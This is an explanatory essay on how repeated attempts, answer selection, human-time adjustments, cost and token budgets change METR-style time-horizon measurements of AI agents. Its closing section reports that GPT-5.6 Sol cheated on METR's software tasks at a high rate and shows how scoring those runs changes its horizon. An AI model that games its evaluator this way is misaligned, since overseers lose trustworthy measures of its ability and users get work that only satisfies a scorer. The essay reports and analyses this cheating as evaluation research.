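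Such a checker can also choose among complete runs, but each run again needs its own copy. With five runs to choose from, it did as well as other checkers did with eight.

The checker's approval is less reliable when the agent is weak. Of the runs the checker approved, 94.0% were successful for Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 88.5% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a smaller model that completed only 22.4% of the tasks. In the live shop, a check can show that Mei needs help from staff, but it cannot cancel the exchange.

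An agent may be able to correct its own mistake if it checks its work before ending the run. Shen, Bai and colleagues (*Thinking vs. Doing*, 2025) tested this on 62 WebArena tasks with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. Whenever the agent declared a task complete, they asked it to reconsider. The success rate rose from about 23% to at least 28%, a gain of roughly three tasks. Using a similar amount of computing for longer reasoning or for votes at each step added less than three percentage points.

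In one run, the agent stopped because the desired address was visible in the address book. When asked to check again, it went on to change the address, as the task required. It could recover because it had omitted a step but had not yet taken a wrong action. But repeated requests to reconsider also led the agent to replace correct answers with wrong ones, and its score on map tasks fell. Shen and colleagues then trained the model with gradually longer runs, so that it learned when to backtrack or start a new search. This raised its score by 8 points on WebArena and by 9 on WebVoyager, another set of web tasks. Extra actions don't count towards the score on these benchmarks, as they do on ARC-AGI-3.

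A simple model shows how much irreversible mistakes limit such retries. Suppose each attempt has a chance s of success, a chance h of failing without changing anything and a chance d of failing in a way that nobody can undo. If the agent recognises each outcome and tries again only after a harmless failure, its chance of success within K attempts is

P(success) = s × (1 − h^K)/(1 − h)

As K grows, this approaches s/(s + d). With s = 60%, h = 30% and d = 10%, the results are as follows.

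| Attempts allowed | With a reset after every failure | In the live system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 78% |
| 5 | 99% | 86% |

More attempts still help in the live system, but they cannot raise the success rate above 86%. Both columns are optimistic because they are calculated as if attempts were independent, but Kimi-K3's results suggest that an agent that has failed once is more likely to fail again.

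GPT-4o's failures on τ-bench include both mistakes that it could have corrected afterward and mistakes that it could not. Of the 36 failures that Yao and colleagues attributed to the agent, 19% were requests it only partly completed. In one of them, a customer wanted to correct the address on all her orders, and the agent stopped after checking one. A later check could have fixed this. Another customer wanted to exchange two items from one order. The agent submitted only the first exchange, and the shop's rules then blocked the second, so a check would have helped only before that submission.

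## What resampling does to task horizons, and how to correct for it

How much extra attempts distort a task horizon depends on the formula that turns a success rate into a length of time.

### METR's horizon model

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method with 170 software and research tasks. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take many hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Each AI agent then made about eight runs per task, and METR fitted this curve to its success rates:

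log-odds of success = β × log₂(horizon / task length)

The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. On a task exactly as long as the horizon, the right side is zero and p is 50%. The slope β sets how fast success falls on longer tasks. It averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks, which means that each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 1.8. Turned round, the formula converts a success rate on tasks of one length into a horizon:

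horizon = task length × 2^(log-odds / β)

An agent that completes 80% of one-hour tasks has log-odds of 1.39, so with β = 0.6 its 50% horizon is about five hours. Kwa and colleagues similarly found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon.

METR now runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It averages these runs, so its horizons are based on single-attempt scores. A single run can still be long, because METR sets token limits high enough for success rates to level off.

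Horizon estimates are rough. In a January 2026 post on the method's limitations, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. A horizon can also fall when a model's results improve. In March 2026, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A selector that removed only failures on easy tasks could therefore raise a model's score and still shorten its horizon.

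### Mathematics, software and computer use in July 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the model to nine existing benchmarks. Some have only a published overall score, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope (β). In those cases METR assumed β was 0.6 and looked for the horizon at which the model would predict the published score, given estimates of how long each task takes a person. It also allowed for lucky guesses, assuming a 25% chance of guessing correctly on a four-option question and 0.1% on an AIME question.

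Mathematics contests, scientific questions, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks all had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. The comparison does not show mathematics far ahead of METR's software tasks. METR's January 2026 post repeated both findings and again called the horizons for mathematics "fairly similar".

Resampling could have affected only some of these figures, because the scores came from different places.

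| Benchmark | Source of human times | Source of AI scores |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | mostly timed attempts | METR, about eight runs per task |
| Mock AIME | estimates from the length of the exam | Epoch AI |
| GPQA Diamond | estimates by two experts per question | Epoch AI |
| SWE-bench Verified | estimates collected by OpenAI | Epoch AI |
| MATH | one METR researcher's attempts at 28 questions | public leaderboard |
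| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | a rule of thumb of 8, 20 or 40 minutes | public leaderboard |
| OSWorld | length of human demonstrations | public leaderboard |
| WebArena | recordings of human attempts | public leaderboard |

Epoch AI tested every model in a standardised way, but METR warns that leaderboards mix harnesses and may not give comparable scores. The Mock AIME horizon is based on success rates on individual questions, so it almost certainly doesn't reflect majority voting. Some computer-use entries may have run the model several times and selected an answer. If so, their horizons are too long, and the gap with mathematics is wider than METR estimated. Inaccurate clicking is a likelier cause of the gap than any difference in the number of attempts, since OSWorld's developers found it in more than three-quarters of 550 failures.

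GPT-5's later runs on OSWorld with Agent S3 allow a rough update. Epoch AI gives a median human time of about 112 seconds for OSWorld tasks, which rises to 155 seconds with METR's allowance for human failure. Assuming that every task has this length and that β = 0.6, the scores from the same ten runs per task convert to the following task horizons.

| Rule | Score | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| all ten runs succeed (pass^10) | 35% | 1.3 minutes |
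| average of single runs | 62.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| one run chosen by a judge model | 69.9% | 6.8 minutes |
| at least one run succeeds (pass@10) | 79% | 12 minutes |

METR reports a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 on METR's software tasks, about 29 times the single-run horizon on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark. Even with ten tries at each OSWorld task and an answer key to pick out a correct one, the OSWorld horizon would still be 11 times shorter. Resampling can make a gap this large harder to measure accurately, but it could not have produced it.

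### o1's AIME scores as horizons

The three scores OpenAI reported for o1 on the 2024 AIME show how much one model's horizon can vary within a single exam. The exam has 15 questions and lasts 180 minutes, an average of 12 minutes per question. If every question took 12 minutes, the scores would convert to horizons as follows.

| How o1 answered | Score | Horizon with β = 0.6 | Horizon with β = 1.2 |
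|---|---|---|---|
| one sample | 74% | 40 minutes | 22 minutes |
| vote over 64 samples | 83% | 75 minutes | 30 minutes |
| re-ranking of 1,000 samples | 93% | 238 minutes | 53 minutes |

With β = 0.6, the vote nearly doubles the horizon and the re-ranking multiplies it by almost six. Comparing the 93% for mathematics with single runs for software would show a large lead for mathematics that came entirely from the extra samples and the scoring function.

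Doubling the slope, β, reduces these ratios to their square roots, 1.4 and 2.4, because the exponent is the log-odds divided by β. METR found a slope well above 0.6 on LiveCodeBench, so the smaller ratios may be more accurate for some contests. Anyone who converts an overall score into a horizon without knowing the slope should give a range.

Converting scores to horizons is especially unreliable near 100%. If o1 had averaged half a question more, scoring about 96%, its horizon with β = 0.6 would have doubled again to roughly 470 minutes. No AIME question takes a capable student even four hours, so these horizons are longer than any task on the exam. METR acknowledges that many of its own cross-domain horizons are also outside the range of task lengths in the benchmarks.

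### What eight attempts would do

METR's eight runs per task could also produce a pass@8 or a pass^8. Suppose the runs are independent and the evaluator counts a task as solved if any of the eight succeeds. The new horizon is the task length at which pass@8 is 50%:

1 − (1 − p)^8 = 0.5, so p = 8.3%

Eight independent runs have a 50% chance of at least one success when each run's success rate, p, is 8.3%. The log-odds at that rate are −2.40. If log-odds fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, this corresponds to four doublings, so the 50% horizon is 16 times as long as for a single run. For a 50% chance that all eight runs succeed, p has to be 91.7%, and the horizon is one-sixteenth as long.

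Those factors come from the tail of the logistic curve, where a model still succeeds 8% of the time on tasks 16 times longer than its horizon. A different curve gives a different answer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Toby Ord is a philosopher at the University of Oxford. His model has only one parameter:

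chance of success = 2^(−task length / horizon)

If success falls exponentially with task length, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. This pattern would arise if long tasks consisted of many steps and a failure at any step ruined the whole task. Eight attempts have a 50% chance of producing at least one success when each attempt has an 8.3% chance. On this curve, success falls to 8.3% at only 3.6 times the horizon, so pass@8 multiplies the horizon by 3.6. Pass^8, which requires all eight attempts to succeed, divides the horizon by exactly eight, because eight successes in a row are as unlikely as one success on a task eight times as long.

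Ord judged by eye that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, better for some models and worse for others. In a March 2026 analysis, METR tested a broader family of survival curves that includes Ord's as a special case. This family predicted success on unseen tasks about as well as the logistic model. The data therefore give little reason to prefer a factor of 16 over one of 3.6.

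Both calculations also assume that attempts are independent, but METR's results for GPT-5 show that they are far from independent. METR reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, never succeeds on another third and has mixed results on the rest. So at least one run succeeds on about two-thirds of these tasks, which are near GPT-5's horizon. If attempts were independent, eight of them would produce at least one success on more than 99% of such tasks. With β = 0.6, a score of two-thirds at the single-attempt horizon corresponds to a new horizon about 2.2 times as long.

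| Assumption | pass@8 | pass^8 | GPT-5's horizon of 2 h 17 min would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent attempts, logistic curve, β = 0.6 | × 16 | ÷ 16 | 37 hours or 9 minutes |
| independent attempts, logistic curve, β = 1.2 | × 4 | ÷ 4 | 9 hours or 34 minutes |
| independent attempts, constant failure rate | × 3.6 | ÷ 8 | 8 hours or 17 minutes |
| GPT-5's actual pattern of successes, β = 0.6 | × 2.2 | ÷ 2.2 | 5 hours or 1 hour |

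The last row is a rough estimate, because METR rounds the fractions to thirds and the slope may change with the scoring rule. It reduces the effect of eight tries to about the size of METR's usual error bars, which have historically been a factor of two in each direction. But pass@8 can only lengthen a horizon, while the errors those bars represent can also shorten it.

### How METR counted human failures

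Human task times can also include repeated attempts. Because some people fail, METR lengthened the task times for AIME, MATH and OSWorld to the total time people would be expected to spend if they attempted a task one after another until someone succeeded. If every attempt takes equally long, this means dividing the time per attempt by the human success rate. OSWorld's human testers succeeded 72.36% of the time, so its task times increased by 38%.

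The adjustment is much larger for the hardest AIME questions. METR's reference student gets about ten of the 15 questions right, and their success rate falls from 98% on the first question to 10% on the last. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives times from about 5 to 24 minutes. If the last question is also the longest, its adjusted time is about four hours.

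METR made no such adjustment to its own software tasks, whose lengths are based only on the times of people who succeeded. Kwa and colleagues report that 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded on the two sets that contain the longer tasks. Dividing the task lengths by that 51% success rate would almost double them, and therefore the horizons.

METR's rationale for the difference was that many of its human testers failed for reasons that do not apply to a model, such as lacking the right expertise or not really trying. Epoch AI adds that the payment scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early. Doubling the task lengths would therefore probably overcorrect, but METR accepts that leaving them unchanged may make its software horizons too short compared with those in other domains.

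For o1, a flat version of the adjustment would count each 12-minute question as 18 minutes, because the reference student answers two-thirds of the questions correctly. The three horizons would become 60, 112 and 357 minutes. Their ratios to each other would stay the same, but all three would rise by half relative to software, an increase not much smaller than the one from the 64-sample vote. A fair comparison would use one rule for human failure in every domain, or show the results with and without the adjustment.

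The choice of whom to time can matter even more. When METR timed people on issues from its own code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A model's horizon on those issues would therefore be 5 to 18 times as long if it were based on the contractors' times instead of the staff's.

### Single attempts, selectors and reliability

The simplest correction is to use the average score over single attempts in every domain. This would leave o1 with a horizon of 40 minutes and exclude both higher figures. METR and Epoch AI already score models this way, so adopting it would take little work.

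Counting attempts has a weakness, because one attempt can involve very different amounts of work, as it does with parallel reasoning. A single agent run may also contain many submissions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let six models submit up to 999 answers within one run. They counted the run as a success if any submission was correct, even when the model had received no feedback. Compared with counting only the first submission, this raised scores by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and by 14 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench.

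Part of that gain depends on having an answer key to identify the correct submission. When McFadyen and colleagues graded only the first or last submission without feedback, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Their small pilot suggests that using a model to choose the submission could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

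A rule that allows selectors but never the answer key would address this problem. On OSWorld, it would keep GPT-5's 6.8-minute horizon after selection and reject the 12-minute horizon from pass@10. It would also accept proofs checked in Lean. But it would allow all three of o1's AIME scores, since OpenAI obtained them without the key. A user could get any score the rule allows, but the rule doesn't limit what they would have to pay, so each score should be reported with its cost.

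An airline would care more about the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time than about its 50% horizon. A higher threshold guards against lucky successes, but only if it applies to single attempts, because it does not remove the effect of resampling. With independent attempts and β = 0.6, pass@8 lengthens the 50% horizon by a factor of 16 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 28, since retries are especially good at turning moderate success rates into high ones.

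High success thresholds are also hard to measure. On METR's curve with β = 0.6, the 99% horizon is 1/200 of the 50% horizon, while in Ord's model it is 1/70. The January 2026 post estimates that measuring the 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. The 80% horizon is more practical to measure, but METR derives it from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so it provides little independent evidence.

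### Charging extra attempts against human wages

If every sample counts towards the price, 64 tries are worthwhile only if the extra tries are worth their cost. The natural comparison is with what a person would charge for the same task. In METR's cost data, software engineers charge at best $120 an hour, and at that rate the median OSWorld task would cost $3.73. One GPT-5 run cost about $0.72, but ten runs with a judge cost $8.33, more than twice the engineer's price. A budget equal to the human cost would cover about four GPT-5 runs and the judge, which would put the model's horizon between 4.7 and 6.8 minutes.

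In a July 2026 note on capability metrics, METR lays out several ways to build cost into a measurement.

- Score at fixed spending gives every agent the same budget, which works well if more money would hardly improve the score.
- Cost at a fixed score records how much an agent must spend to reach a chosen result, but gives no figure for an agent that never reaches it.
- The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person with the same budget. It has no finite value once the agent wins at every budget.
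- Human-relative cost divides what a person would charge for a given result by what the agent costs. It remains usable when agents are better than people at every budget.

METR mostly declines to say which metric is best in which situation, but it classifies best-of-n selection as part of the harness. On this view, extra samples are a legitimate use of the budget as long as their cost is counted.

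The note also describes cost-of-pass, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. An agent that costs $1 per attempt and succeeds one time in four would cost $4 per success. This assumes that retries are independent, that the user can recognise a success and that failures do no damage. The first assumption is doubtful for GPT-5, and the last is false in a live shop, where a customer-service agent can issue wrong refunds. METR says that costs should ideally include everything spent, not just computing, which would include those refunds.

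### Are longer horizons costing more?

Cost matters for the trend in horizons as well as for comparisons between domains. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks whether part of METR's trend comes from rising spending. He divides the cost of completing a task at a model's horizon by the hours the task would take a human. From a METR chart, he finds that models are cheapest per human hour well below their maximum horizon and become expensive as they approach it.

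| Model | Cost per human hour on shorter tasks | Cost per human hour near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 | $120 |
| o3 | $40 | $350 |

Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per human hour. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, but cautioned that the chart covered few models, that he had not plotted cost against release date, and that the prices for OpenAI's reasoning models may have been too high. He later described it in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* as "weak evidence of a noisy trend".

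Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* disagrees with him. A task that takes a person twice as long should need roughly twice as much compute, just as it needs twice the wages. Redwood Research would therefore worry only if AI costs were rising as a fraction of human costs. It suspects that this fraction held steady for most of the progress in 2025, though the curves in its post are illustrative and use invented data.

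Ord and Redwood Research use more similar methods than it appears. Ord's hourly cost is the AI's cost divided by the time a human would take, so dividing it by a human wage of $120 an hour gives Redwood Research's measure, the AI's cost as a fraction of the human's. GPT-5 costs about 11% as much as a human on 45-minute tasks and about the same as a human on two-hour tasks. Ord and Redwood Research disagree about which point on the curve to track. METR's headline horizons come from near the limit, where Ord's hourly costs are high, so his warning applies to them. Redwood Research asks whether newer models can do more at the same low fraction of human cost, and capping that fraction would test this directly.

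Resampling is a clear case of what Redwood Research calls inference scaling. A vote over 64 answers uses about 64 times as much computing as a single answer, but the question still takes a person 12 minutes, so the ratio of computing to human time also rises about 64-fold.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers some support for Redwood Research's premise. For 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, it compares the fewest tokens any agent used to succeed with the time the task takes a human. The tokens needed grew in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long needed 1.6 to 2 times as many. Longer tasks therefore used more computing in total, but no more per human hour. However, because these figures cover only the most economical successes, they are weak evidence of how much computing it takes to reach METR's plateau.

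### Showing the whole curve

McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores over a wide range of compute and stating the rules for feedback, resubmission and parallel attempts. Their results show why one budget is not enough. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 12 points on FrontierMath, while almost doubling the usual limit on SWE-Bench Pro added only 0.3 points.

They also tested whether a fixed budget works better as one long run or as ten shorter ones. The last column of the table converts each change into a horizon factor with β = 0.6, treating all tasks in a benchmark as equally long.

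| Benchmark | One long run | At least one of ten short runs | Implied horizon factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 4.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 2.4 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 1.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 1.2 |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 1.2 |

This is the most direct measurement here of how much the effect of resampling can vary between kinds of work. At equal compute, ten tries would lengthen the horizon by a factor of 2.4 to 4.4 on the two question-and-answer benchmarks, but by a factor of at most 1.4 where the model works in an environment with tools. The HealthBench factor is the least meaningful because the researchers converted a continuous score to pass or fail by splitting it at the median.

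FrontierMath resembles the software tasks in this table, so the results don't divide neatly into mathematics and software. FrontierMath runs here use tools and build on earlier work, and splitting the token budget into shorter runs interrupts that process. Ten short runs overtook one long run only at 9 to 10 million tokens on FrontierMath and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with about 219,000 on Humanity's Last Exam. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, however. Ten short runs also helped newer models less, and on FrontierMath three of the six models did worse with them than with one long run.

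All the figures for ten runs rely on the answer key. A complete chart would therefore plot separate curves for averaged single runs, runs chosen by a selector and pass@k against cost relative to human labour. Readers could then compare two domains at the same relative cost and see how much of any lead depended on selection. Such charts are expensive to produce, and most leaderboards do not collect the data for them.

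The token budget can change a horizon as much as any of the resampling rules. AISI estimates that the 80%-reliability horizon of frontier models on its cyber tasks rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, partly because a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first and newer models are better at using the extra tokens.

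Agents given a higher limit may not use it. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* cites PostTrainBench, which gives agents ten hours to train a language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several of OpenAI's Codex models stopped after two to four hours on average. The horizontal axis of a compute curve should therefore show how much compute agents used as well as how much they were allowed.

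### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

These corrections don't help if evaluators can't agree on which runs succeeded. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. Sol's horizon depends mainly on how METR scores the runs with cheating, and R&D World lists the three results.

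| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| count them as failures | about 11.3 hours |
| leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| count them as successes | more than 270 hours |

METR does not regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, even though they all come from the same runs of the same model. That range is wider than both the one o1's three AIME scores produce and the factor of 16 for eight independent attempts.

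Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out the cheating runs removed data from some of the most informative tasks. This is why the middle estimate has such a wide interval. Only a few tasks in METR's suite are long enough to test a model like Sol, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable with the current suite.

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. This estimate is closest to what a user would get, since a program that only satisfies the scorer is useless to someone who needs it to work. It may still underestimate Sol, which might have completed some of those tasks without cheating if it had not found a shortcut.
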